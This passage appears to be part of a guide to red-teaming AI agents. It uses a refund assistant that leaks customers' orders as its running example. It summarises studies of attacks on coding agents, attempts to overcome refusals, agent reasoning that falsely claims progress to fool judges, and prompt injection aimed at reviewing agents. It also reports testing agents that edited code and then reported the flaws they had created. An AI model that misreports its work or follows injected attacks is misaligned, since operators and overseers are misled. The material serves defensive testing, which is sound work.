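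*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how an agent's written reasoning affects judges by rewriting that reasoning in 800 recorded runs of web agents, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. When the new reasoning claimed progress the agent hadn't made, two of the nine judges wrongly accepted failed runs 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Warning one of the two, GPT-4o, not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced its increase from 27 points to 18.

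Judges did better in *SIRAJ* (2025), where a model agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 test cases. This may be because *SIRAJ*'s judge had to decide whether the actions in a trace were unsafe, while Advani's judges had to detect that a necessary action was missing or wrong. The shop's testers could use a judge to flag insulting replies, but they should read a sample of its verdicts themselves, including runs it marked as failures. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) recommends a second check by a model that doesn't see the first verdict.

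### Rules and checks of the system's state

A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, but it can be consistently wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks because its scoring rule checked only for a forbidden phrase. On inspection, most of these were refusals that quoted the phrase.

The damage from such errors depends on how often attacks really succeed. If a share π of attempts succeeds, the rule detects a share η of the real successes, and it wrongly flags a share φ of the failures, then

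share of reported successes that are real = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

*Agentic Security* estimates that the pattern-matching rules in common tools flag about 90% of the attacks that work (η ≈ 0.9) and about 30% of those that fail (φ ≈ 0.3). If one attack in ten really works, then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%, of reported successes would be real.

The shop's canary rule could fail in the same way if an attacker wrote "velmorin" in an email and the assistant quoted it back. The testers avoid this by keeping canaries out of their own emails and checking who received each reply. In *ACEA* (2026), a platform that sets attacking and defending models against each other, testers can declare such markers before the attack. When a marker matches, the platform decides the outcome without a judge. It reports disclosures outside the declared goal separately. If a test for leaked orders exposed the system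 prompt, the shop could also report that disclosure separately.

A rule that checks the trace depends on what the tools return. In an example from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged success message, and ended the task without checking the order. A rule that looked only for a successful response would have made the same mistake, but checking the order's status would have shown that there was no return.

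State checks also need to run at the right time and in the right place. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025) uses three kinds for agents that run commands. The first looks for the attack's effect from a separate session, such as a missing file. The second runs inside the agent's own session, where temporary settings are visible. The third triggers anything the agent may have left to run later. The refund assistant's notes need the third kind, because a harmful note has no visible effect until the next customer writes.

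### Two studies that judge by execution

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI agent that attacks coding agents and adapts to the results. The main test has 810 cases across 27 risk scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive file. The target works in an isolated container, and a script for each scenario inspects the outcome. For a deletion, the script checks whether the file still exists. If the file is gone, the attack counts as a success, even if the agent apologised, and the script restores the file for the next case. If the file remains, the script looks for refusal phrases to tell whether the agent refused or tried and failed.

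The original test requests succeeded in 55.46% of cases against the OpenCodeInterpreter agent and 56.67% against an agent built on ReAct, a common agent design. RedCodeAgent raised these rates to 72.47% and 75.93%. It also found 82 successful attacks on OpenCodeInterpreter and 78 on the ReAct agent where all the other methods had failed.

Five established techniques for overcoming a model's refusals succeeded less often against OpenCodeInterpreter than the original requests did. One lowered the refusal rate from 14.70% to 12.84%, but the success rate also fell slightly. Guo and colleagues explain that an attack can avoid a refusal and still fail, because the agent must also write and run working code.

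RedCodeAgent could take up to 35 steps per case, which gave it more chances to succeed than the original requests had. In a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues counted a case as successful if the original request or any of four established techniques worked. Together, these had a success rate of 68.64% against OpenCodeInterpreter, about four percentage points below RedCodeAgent's.

Scripts decided the outcome only in this main test. In another test, which asked agents to write malicious software, GPT-4o judged the results. Human reviewers checked only attacks that GPT-4o had judged successful and agreed with 90.5% of those judgments, so the figure doesn't measure how many real successes GPT-4o missed.

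In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote attacks that presented harmful operations as routine engineering work, but it did not decide whether they had succeeded. A separate test for each operation checked the tool calls, program output or changed files for evidence of success. Every run started in a fresh container.

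The researchers first made each request directly, then tried a disguised version. If the agent refused the disguised version, the attacking model revised the explanation. If the agent accepted but the operation failed, the model revised the procedure or the setup. The model had up to two rounds of revision, with up to four variants in each, and stopped at the first success.

Across twelve combinations of open-source agent and model, the average rate of confirmed harmful actions rose from 44% to 74% for requests that included program code, and from 28% to about 53% for requests that contained only a description. The paper's text describes 44% and 28% as refusal rates, but its results table lists them as average success rates for direct requests. The average refusal rates in the table are about 34% and 52%. For requests with code, success also rose against commercial agents, from 80% to 97%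 for Codex with GPT-5.1 and from 70% to 92% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

Refusals can be a misleading measure of whether an attack worked. With GPT-4o in an agent called CodeAct, for example, refusals of the text descriptions fell from 82% to 5%. A tester who counted everything else as a success would have reported a 95% success rate, but the harmful action took place in only 40% of cases. In the other 55%, the agent neither refused nor produced the harmful result. Ge and colleagues warn against treating such failures as security, since a more capable model might complete the action.

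The final rates include several attempts per goal, so repetition may explain some of the increase. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because three older methods with the same number of attempts made smaller or less consistent gains.

### What six successes in forty runs mean

Suppose the stranger's details appear in 6 of the shop's 40 replies. The attack success rate is 15%, but another 40 runs could easily give 4 successes or 9. The testers can express this uncertainty with a Wilson interval:

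(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 7% to 29%.

A real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of success, ten attempts will all fail with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the attacker has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. At the two ends of the interval, that chance would be about 52% or 97%.

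If none of the 40 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 7%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, the rate at which 40 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. The testers find it by solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, or estimate it by dividing 3 by the number of runs. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that a clean result is good evidence about common failures and poor evidence about rare ones. For example, 520 harmless responses in a row multiply the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but they multiply the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. It takes 299 clean runs to bring the 95% upper bound on the harm rate to 1%.

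### When attempts aren't independent

The 80% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Suppose the testers sent four differently worded emails ten times each, and all six successes came from one of them. That email has a measured success rate of 60%, so an attacker who sends it ten times will almost certainly succeed, while one who repeats any of the other three may never succeed. An attacker who picks one of the four at random and repeats it therefore has about a 25% chance of success, not 80%.

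This kind of variation is common. *Comparison requires valid measurement* estimated success rates separately for 100 harmful prompts and found wide variation that the average hid. So the shop's testers should report the result for each email as well as the total.

Attempts can also affect one another. The testers reset the copy after every run, but the live assistant keeps its notes, which can help or hinder later attempts. To estimate a persistent attacker's chance of success, the testers can run sequences of ten emails without resetting the copy between emails, restore the snapshot after each sequence, and count the sequences with at least one success.

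Adaptive testing can also overstate an attack's success rate, because testers keep the wordings that work and discard the ones that fail. Suppose they try 20 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 10%. There is about a 77% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times, giving it a measured rate of 30% or higher. Testers should choose the best wording, stop changing it, and measure its success rate again using only new runs.

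Even the new rate applies only when someone sends that particular email. It isn't the share of ordinary conversations that will leak an order, since most customers never ask about a stranger's purchase. To estimate everyday risk, the shop would also need to know how many customers attack it, how often they try and how skilled they are. Kaur notes that the measured rate depends on the attack method, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as the model, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

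### Finding the component at fault

Once an attack works, the testers switch off or replace one component at a time and run it again.

| Change | If the leaks stop | If the leaks continue |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with a script that requests the stranger's order and copies the result into the reply | Some code blocks the disclosure after all | No code prevents it, whatever the model does |
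| Replace the stored notes with neutral ones of similar length | The old notes contributed | The attack doesn't need the notes |
| Use a different model | The leak depends partly on the original model's behaviour | The weakness isn't specific to that model |
| Add a check that the order belongs to the sender | The missing check was an enabling condition, a property without which the attack fails | The details reach the reply by another route |

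Each comparison should change only one thing. Emptying the notes file would also shorten the prompt, so the testers use neutral notes instead. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues kept the tasks and files identical and changed only the instruction that required the agent either to delegate work to other agents or to do it all itself.

Small differences can be due to chance. Suppose leaks fall from 6 in 40 runs to 2 in 40 after the testers replace the notes. If the notes had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the testers need more runs before concluding that the notes caused the leaks. With the scripted model, one run is usually enough.

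An attack may also depend on more than one condition. The leak happens only if the lookup tool allows access to the order and the model discloses it, so changing either could stop the attack. The shop should repair the tool, because the rule can be enforced there in code. In other cases, either of two components can cause the leak on its own. If the stranger's details are in both the notes and the order database, removing one source may change nothing, and the testers have to remove both to understand the result.

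### Reducing an attack to its essentials

The first successful email might contain a story about a lost parcel, a claim to be the buyer's brother and an urgent deadline. The testers remove one part at a time and repeat the attack, putting the part back if the attack fails, until they can't remove anything else. If a plain question with an order number is enough, the shop has to fix the lookup, because a filter for suspicious stories wouldn't help.

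Randomness makes this slow because an attack with a 15% success rate fails ten times in a row about 20% of the time, so ten failures don't prove that the missing sentence mattered. Twenty failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. It is therefore best to start with the most reliable version of the attack. Testers should also retest an attack after making corrections, since Comet's testers found that fixing accidental spelling mistakes stopped one of their attacks from working.

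### When to stop

Searching for an attack and measuring its success rate need different stopping rules. During a search, testers can stop at the first success they can reproduce or when their budget runs out. More steps bring diminishing returns. In RedCodeAgent's attacks on OpenCodeInterpreter, where a step was a use of a tool or a request to the target, 91.1% of successes took four steps or fewer. The rest took five to eleven, so a limit of four would have missed them.

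To measure how often an attack succeeds, the testers should choose the number of runs in advance. If they stop as soon as the rate looks high, they will tend to overestimate it. They can skip a longer measurement if it wouldn't change the decision. For example, the shop should fix the lookup tool before customers use it, whether the true rate of leaked orders is 7% or 29%.

Showing that an attack rarely works may take far more runs than the shop can do. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over ten independent attempts, each attempt must have a success rate of about 0.5% or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600 runs without a single leak, and the result would apply only to the emails tested. Adding an ownership check to the lookup tool would take much less work, and the testers could confirm that it works with a few direct calls.

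## Recording and reporting what was found

The testers have found that the refund assistant sometimes gives one customer the details of another's order. The developer who has to fix this may not have seen any of the tests, and the test environment will be gone by the time someone checks the fix. So the written finding has to contain everything another person needs to repeat the attack and remove its cause.

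### What a finding contains

To repeat the attack, the developer needs the attacker's starting position, the steps, the trace of at least one successful run, and the versions of the code, model and prompts. The harm and the number of successes help the operator decide how urgent the repair is. The report has to include the total number of runs too, because six successes in 40 runs and six in 4,000 call for different responses.

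The developer also needs the testers' explanation of the attack, including the condition that made it possible, a proposed repair that removes that condition, and an observation that would show the explanation is wrong. Without that observation, a developer whose repair fails can't easily tell whether the code is faulty or the testers misunderstood the cause.

The complete finding for the leaked orders might look like this:

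| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Anyone who quotes an order number may receive details of another customer's order |
| Versions | Scaffold 4.2, system prompt 17, the provider's model version of 1 June, default sampling settings |
| Attacker's position | Can email the public mailbox and needs no account. Order numbers run in sequence, so guessing one is easy |
| Starting state | Snapshot 3, with invented customers A and B. The name, item and delivery instructions in B's order each contain a different canary |
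| Steps | Restore the snapshot. From A's address, send stored email 7, which asks about B's order. Search the reply for B's canaries |
| Trace | Logs hold all 40 runs. In run 12, the model requests the lookup, the tool returns B's full record, and the reply to A includes B's item and delivery instructions |
| Success count | 6 of 40 runs, or 15% (95% interval: 7% to 29%). In 10 runs where A asked about A's own order, nothing from B's order appeared |
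| Enabling condition | The lookup tool returns any order without checking whether it belongs to the person who will receive the reply |
| Evidence for the explanation | When a script replaces the model, requests B's order and copies it into the reply, the leak occurs every time. With a temporary ownership check in the tool, it never occurs |
| Harm | A stranger learns what a customer bought and how to deliver to them. Repeated emails could expose many customers, and the shop can't undo a disclosure |
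| Proposed repair | The tool returns an order only if the order's email address matches the address that will receive the reply. It also refuses if the comparison stops with an error |
| What would show the explanation wrong | B's details still reach A after the tool has refused to return B's order |

The finding refers to the email by number because reports often circulate widely. The testers keep the email's text in a separate file that only a few people can open.

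The proposed repair would also stop the assistant from answering customers who ordered from one address and write from another, so the shop may want to send those cases to staff.

### Why a working attack is not enough

Suppose the testers had kept only email 7, and the shop later switched to a newer model without changing the lookup tool. If someone sent the email 40 times and nothing leaked, the shop would close the case. But the newer model may just respond differently to that wording, and another email might still work. A tester who knew the enabling condition could call the lookup tool directly, see that it still returns B's order, and keep the case open.

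| Result of the retest | Enabling condition still present | Enabling condition gone |
|---|---|---|
| The old attack works | The flaw remains | The explanation was wrong or incomplete |
| The old attack fails | The attack may no longer fit, so testers should write new ones | The repair has probably worked |

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system whose AI agents attack Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models. Before the system designs an attack, one agent has to write down why the attack should work and what would refute that explanation. After the run, another agent compares the trace with the prediction. If the attack worked for some other reason, the run doesn't count as confirming the explanation.

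The system keeps an explanation for reuse only after at least three confirmations, including one from a successful attack. It also requires that

(confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + refutations + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations and one refutation are enough (4/6, or 0.67), but three confirmations and two refutations are not (4/7, or 0.57).

One of the 117 explanations it kept resembles the shop's problem. The agent accepted a person's claim to own something without proof, which was possible because a privileged action required no independent authorisation. If the agent had verified ownership, that would have refuted the explanation. The record lists eight confirmations and no refutations.

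Mao and colleagues then tested the explanations on cases the system hadn't seen, with one attempt per case. Attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods. Those methods store things like successful prompts, strategies or attack programs.

Part of that gap probably comes from better models. The new system searched for attacks with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while its rivals used Qwen-3.7-Max. When the researchers reran their system with Qwen against one of the target models, it tied with the best of four rivals on one benchmark and led by about 1 point on another and 11 on the third. The 32.8% is also fairly easy to beat, since replaying the attacks published with the benchmarks succeeded about 37% of the time, going by the averages in the paper's main results table.

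A separate experiment gives better evidence that the explanations themselves help. When the system kept successful attacks without checking whether they had worked for the stated reason, success on unseen cases fell in all six combinations of benchmark and agent, by 13.4 points on average.

Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to design repairs. They grouped the explanations into families and wrote one repair for each family, aimed at the condition that made its attacks possible. One such repair requires the operator's authorisation before a privileged change. When they replayed the attacks on one benchmark, AgentHazard, with all the repairs in place, the success rate fell by 41 percentage points on average, to about 35%. With the best general-purpose defence they tried, the rate was about 14 points higher. Because the attacks were unchanged, the result doesn't show how well the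 repairs would hold against an attacker who knew about them and adapted.

*Agent Hacks Agents* is a preprint in which the testers are AI agents. Their targets worked on benchmark tasks, with Claude Code's approval prompts switched off. The results therefore can't show how much human testers would gain from recording explanations for a real product. But for the shop, an explanation adds only a few sentences to each finding, so even a modest benefit would justify including it.

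### Scoring severity

Developers often have more findings than they have time to fix, so reports usually include a severity score. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor records how the attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, whether another person has to take part, and how much harm it does. A fixed formula converts these ratings into the score. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which assesses the security of agents' skills, keeps CVSS because security teams already use it in their tickets, deadlines and release rules.

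An attacker can cause the order leak with an ordinary email, without an account or any action by staff. CVSS 4.0 scores the leak at 6.9, the top of the Medium band, if the testers rate the loss of confidentiality as low, and at 8.7, in the High band, if they rate it as high. The formula doesn't include the success rate. The closest item is a yes-or-no field for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, so an email that works in 1 of 40 runs could get the same score as one that works in 20 of 40.

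CVSS also doesn't measure how easily text can take over a prompt. *SkillVetBench* reports CVSS scores of only 1.84 for data exposure and 2.30 for supply-chain risk, yet it marks both as suspicious because the danger comes from a skill's instructions or from something the skill loads while running.

Severity scores for similar attacks can differ widely. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) gives 7.5 to a prompt injection that steers clinical recommendations. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives 2.1 to one that gradually makes an online assistant less accurate. The two sources use different versions of CVSS, but they also assume very different harm. Scores also depend on the scoring method. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with two methods and found six critical threats with an older OWASP method and none with CVSS 3.1. A report should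 therefore explain the choices behind a score as well as give the number.

OWASP has since developed a scoring system for agents, called AIVSS. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score, C, and adds an amount for features of the agent that could make the harm worse:

AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × (F/10) × T] × M

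F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 without effective safeguards and falls to 0.67 with strong, validated ones.

For the refund assistant, the testers might give autonomy, control by natural language, unpredictability and lasting memory a score of 1 each, tools, use of context and lack of visibility 0.5 each, and the other three factors 0. F is then 5.5. With C = 6.9, T = 0.97 and M = 1, the result is 8.6, which raises the leak's rating from Medium to High.

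OWASP recommends thinking about agents in terms of probability, but its AIVSS formula has no term for an attack's success rate either. Because unpredictable behaviour raises the score, an attack that works less often can even score slightly higher. If the assistant were fully predictable and leaked the order every time, F would be 4.5 and the score 8.3, lower than for a leak in 15% of runs.

That difference wouldn't matter if the shop followed OWASP's advice to treat scores in the same band as equal. OWASP also warns against averaging scores across findings. The simplest approach is for testers to use the band to describe the harm a successful attack would do, and to put the success rate and number of runs next to it.

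### Failed attempts and untested areas

If a report lists only successful attacks, the shop can't tell a part of the assistant that withstood 200 attempts from one that nobody examined. Testers should also record each failed attack, how many times they tried it and where it failed, so that the next team doesn't repeat the work.

What a failed attack means depends on where it stopped. Mao and colleagues list 269 rejected explanations, with a summary of the reasons for each combination of benchmark, agent and model. In some cases the agent never retrieved the planted text, while in others it read the text and didn't act on it. Only the second kind of failure is evidence that the agent can resist the attack. Similarly, testers learn nothing about the model from a test email that the mail software cut short.

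The report should also list what the testers left out and why. For example, they might have sent only English emails without attachments, used a fake payment company, and run out of time before examining the mail server. The shop can then use the list to decide where to start the next test, and managers are less likely to assume that the agent has no flaws beyond those reported.

### Telling the people who can fix it

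The testers should report a serious finding as soon as they confirm it, before the final report. The shop can then send all order enquiries to staff until the repair is ready, and search its real correspondence for earlier leaks. If it finds any, it may have to notify the affected customers or a regulator.

Sometimes the flaw is in another company's product, such as the model or a software library. The rules of engagement should specify who contacts that company. The first report normally goes through a private channel so that the developer can fix the flaw before attackers learn about it, as Anthropic did with the flaw Chester reported. But developers don't always cooperate, as Trail of Bits found with the browser vendors.

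A public account should give the affected versions, the possible harm and the repair, but leave out the working attack. Testers should also be careful about when they publish an explanation of the attack, because attackers can use it too. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, explanations learned from one model were on average 88% as effective against a second model as explanations learned from the second model itself. Similar agents may therefore remain exposed after one company repairs its own.

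### Disagreement over whether something is a flaw

The shop should repair the tool whatever the model's provider does. The shop's developers might reasonably argue that the model should have refused to discuss a stranger's order, but the provider could reasonably answer that the tool should never have supplied the order.

The shop's head of customer service might instead argue that the assistant is working as intended, because people often ask about a parcel on behalf of a partner or parent. The testers can't settle this, because it depends on who should have access to an order. Once the shop has decided, later testers can use its answer as their standard. If the shop keeps the behaviour, the report should record who accepted the risk, why, and when they will review the decision.

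Outside researchers have had a similar problem with bug bounties that cover only security vulnerabilities, because persuading a model to misuse a tool it is allowed to use may not count as one. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety programme accepts issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and rewards reports of design or implementation issues that lead to material harm. OpenAI may move reports between this programme and its separate security programme, so a researcher can concentrate on demonstrating the harm and leave the classification to the company.

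### Regression tests and retesting

After the shop adds the ownership check, the testers turn the finding into regression tests, which the shop reruns after later changes to check that the flaw hasn't returned.

| Test | Passes if | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Call the lookup tool with A's address and B's order number | The tool refuses | After every change to the code |
| Have a scripted model request B's order and copy the result into a reply | The reply contains none of B's canaries | After every change to the code |
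| Have A ask about A's own order | The assistant answers correctly | After every change to the code, model, prompt or tools |
| Send stored email 7 in 40 separate runs with the real model | No reply to A contains B's canaries | After a change of model, prompt or tools |
| Have a tester write new emails aimed at the same weakness | No reply to A contains B's canaries | After the repair, and after a change of model |

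The testers should first run the two scripted tests on the old version, where both should fail, because a test that passes with and without the repair can't detect the flaw. When they compare the versions, they should keep the starting state, the attack and the oracle identical, as Mao and colleagues do, so that only the repair differs. The third test is needed because a lookup tool that refuses every request would pass all the others.

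A change of model affects some findings much more than others. The ownership check works the same way with any model, but every measured success rate applies only to the model the testers used. This matters most where the shop relies entirely on the model's judgement, as it does with a doubtful story about a cracked kettle. A change of model may also alter how urgent an unrepaired flaw is. *CORTEX* (2025) cites earlier criticism that CVSS is poorly suited to AI systems whose vulnerabilities change over time.

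Old explanations are a good place to start when testing a new model, but they work better on some models than others. On AgentHazard, explanations learned from DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded against MiniMax-M2.7 in 86.7% of cases, more than the 75.6% for those learned from MiniMax itself. But explanations learned from MiniMax succeeded against Kimi-K2.6 in only 43.3% of cases, compared with 71.1% for Kimi's own. If the shop tested a new model using only its old findings, it could miss weaknesses that the previous model didn't have.

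OWASP recommends a new assessment after the owner adds a model, tool, memory store or outside connection, after significant new attack methods appear, and at regular intervals. It also advises assessors to consider how components work together. For example, if the shop gave its assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses, the testers would have to consider what an attacker could do by combining that tool with the order lookup.

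### Records to keep after the environment is gone

Besides the recipe for rebuilding the environment, the testers keep the report, the traces of successful and failed runs, and an index that links each finding to its run numbers, snapshot and versions. The traces become more valuable with time because a provider may withdraw the model version the testers used, and after that nobody can repeat the original runs.

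Testers also keep the code of every oracle and, if a model acted as judge, the model's version and prompt. The system in *Agent Hacks Agents* stores a digital fingerprint of the judge's prompt and won't run if the prompt has changed between tests.

By the end of the engagement, the testers should delete any real customer data that entered the copy by mistake, along with any passwords or keys in the logs. The shop needs to keep email 7 in the restricted file for as long as it runs the regression tests.

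## Using AI tools to read code and run attacks

The shop's testers could give much of the work described so far to a testing agent, an AI agent that reads code or runs attacks. They would still have to decide what it may attack and whether its findings matter.

### What testers hand over and what they keep

A testing agent is most useful for work that is slow to do but quick to check. For example, a map of the refund assistant's scaffold might take a person a day to write, but a tester can check each entry by reading the code it points to.

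| Work | What the testing agent does | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Works within limits that its network and accounts enforce | Agree the limits with the shop |
| Choice of target | Suggests weak points | Choose by reachability, harm and effort |
| Code map | Lists entry points, tools and permission checks | Read the code behind the important entries |
| Stubs | Writes the fake payment company | Compare it with the real company's documentation and recorded replies |
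| Attack variants | Rewords or translates an email and sends each version many times | Choose the hypothesis and ask whether a real customer could do this |
| Judging | Flags likely successes | Check them against the mailbox and database, and read a sample of the failures |
| Severity | Drafts a score | Decide how much the harm matters to the shop |

Running attack variants is an obvious job for software. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* says the catalogue of known attacks has grown too fast for any one person to keep up with. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* says automation makes repeated runs quicker but can't determine what to test for.

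People still set the scope because only the shop can authorise an attack on its systems. The severity of a flaw depends partly on facts that aren't in the code, such as whether customers tend to put door codes in their delivery instructions.

The division of work between people and AI tools is shifting. AI agents can already propose and test explanations for a flaw, as in *Agent Hacks Agents*, and some tools assign a severity score that a person can change.

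### Evidence that automated attacks succeed more often

The largest study of automation, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The data came from Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode invites people to attack language models. In one typical challenge, the user has to extract a secret from a chatbot's instructions. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

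These rates measure whether a user eventually solved a challenge, regardless of the number of attempts. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8, so persistence may explain much of the gap. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt.

The automated group is also small, with 347 user-challenge pairs, and in 187 of them the user also attacked by hand. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

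Users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack script may be more skilled or determined than those who can't. The study can't separate the effect of the script from the effect of skill or determination. Mulla and colleagues also say that people rarely write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes. This may help explain why successful manual efforts took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6. The researchers also had to infer who used automation from the timing and content of the messages, and they think they mislabelled some manual sessions as automated.

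In this study, "automated" includes simple scripts that work through a list of variations. The study is therefore reasonable evidence for using software to repeat and vary an attack, but it doesn't show that an AI agent chooses attacks better than a person does.

### 674 attacks in three hours

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, published by Dreadnode in May 2026) describes an AI agent that chooses its own attacks. The agent receives a goal in ordinary language and selects from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, such as translating it. It then writes the attack code, runs it and scores the responses.

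The researchers had the agent attack Llama Scout, a model from Meta. The agent pursued 68 goals involving harmful or discriminatory content and carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, without the operator writing any code. Each attack could include several trials, for a total of 7,727.

The paper reports a success rate of 85%, but its results table suggests a lower one. The table classes 401 of the 674 attacks as full successes, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. It also lists 573 "findings", which is 85% of 674. If each finding represents one attack, at least 152 findings must be refusals, and 152 is also the number of findings rated low severity. Counting only full successes gives a rate of 59.5%.

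Even that figure depends on a model's judgement, since Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the responses. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that model judges make mistakes, and their software recalculates the totals when a person corrects a verdict.

The three-hour figure comes from a limited test that used three attack methods and five prompt treatments, one of which left the prompt unchanged. Dheekonda and colleagues estimate that a comprehensive assessment would take days, and claim such work used to take weeks. But they don't compare their agent with expert testers under controlled conditions, so the study can't show how much time the agent saves or whether it chooses attacks well.

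Dreadnode also tested Llama Scout without a scaffold or tools, so the success rate doesn't apply to a complete agent such as the refund assistant. The shop could still use the same approach to produce hundreds of variations of email 7 and judge the results with its canary search.

### How instructions affect a testing agent

The wording of a testing agent's instructions can change its results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Instructions for people usually start with an objective, sometimes suggest topics or strategies, and often list what testers must not do. Instructions for AI agents usually start by assigning a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and often specify the output format and claim that the agent has no ethical constraints.

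A team that writes rules of engagement for its human testers should check that its testing agent's prompt contains the same prohibitions and that the agent's network and account limits enforce them.

Feffer and colleagues then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models to measure the effect of different instructions. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers and had a model adapt each one to three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. They used the same attacking model, method for refining attacks and judge throughout.

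Instructions that described the harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. The researchers found the same patterns with a more advanced model as both attacker and target.

AI agents carried out all these attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how the same instructions would affect people. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain part of the effect. The shop shouldn't delete its definition of a leaked order because of this result, especially since a higher success rate is of little use if the attacks that succeed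 are irrelevant.

It makes sense to try several versions of the testing agent's instructions and save each version with its results. The instructions limit what the agent looks for. If the testers ask only for ways to obtain other customers' orders, the agent may never try to get two refunds on one order.

### Flaws found by reading code

Testing agents have also found flaws in the code of real agents. Stanislav Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, reports that his company's AI system took a couple of weeks to find 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities then published for OpenClaw. One of the 15 was critical, with a CVSS score of 9.4, nine were high severity and five were moderate.

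Most of the flaws let someone get past the checks that decide who may contact the agent or what it may run. In the critical case, the check on incoming phone calls accepted callers with no caller ID, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. Tools that read code are well suited to finding this kind of flaw because they can compare what a check does with what it should do, without predicting a model's behaviour.

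Published vulnerabilities with fixes are stronger evidence than an AI judge's scores. But AISLE sells the system and did the counting itself. Its share of the total also depends on how hard other people had looked, and Fort acknowledges that very few had audited OpenClaw. He doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The advisories credit three members of AISLE's team, so it's unclear from the count how much human work the findings needed.

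### Cloudflare's attempts to disprove each finding

False alarms can quickly cancel out the time a testing agent saves. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes several kinds the internet infrastructure company encountered when it used AI agents to search its own code. Some agents edited the program to make their attack work, then reported the flaw they had just created. Others wrote tests that didn't demonstrate a flaw, such as one showing that a function for running commands can run commands. Others assumed an attacker who already had the access the attack was supposed to gain.

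Cloudflare now divides the work among separate agents, ordinary software and people:

1. Three agents map the code and work out who might attack it.
2. Other agents each search for one class of attack. They have to state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses, and supply a test that works on the original code.
3. Ordinary software confirms that the files named in the finding exist and that the test is valid code.
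4. A separate agent tries to disprove the finding. It can't report any findings of its own.
5. A fresh agent, which took no part in the search, checks each surviving finding against the source code.
6. A person reviews any proposed repair before it goes into use.

In the full system, the fresh agent runs on a different model from the agents that searched. It also checks internal documents and settings to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live product.

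By June 2026, the search had produced 20,799 possible findings, of which about 12,057 passed the first round of checks. Findings from another system brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong code, which left 7,245 for its engineers.

That last number is the count of findings sent to engineers, so some may still turn out to be wrong. Cloudflare also doesn't claim to know how many flaws its system misses. A single run of the original version found only about half of the flaws that several runs found together. The system now repeats any search that finds nothing, since a search that ends suspiciously fast has usually crashed.

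The shop could use a much smaller version of this arrangement. One agent might claim that the lookup tool doesn't check who owns an order. A second agent would look for such a check elsewhere in the scaffold, and a third would receive only the claim and the code. Models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes, so Cloudflare's second model may not be the unbiased judge the company describes. Calling the lookup tool directly takes seconds and gives better evidence than agreement between three agents.

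### Code that attacks its reviewer

The code under review can contain indirect prompt injections aimed at the testing agent rather than the agent being tested.

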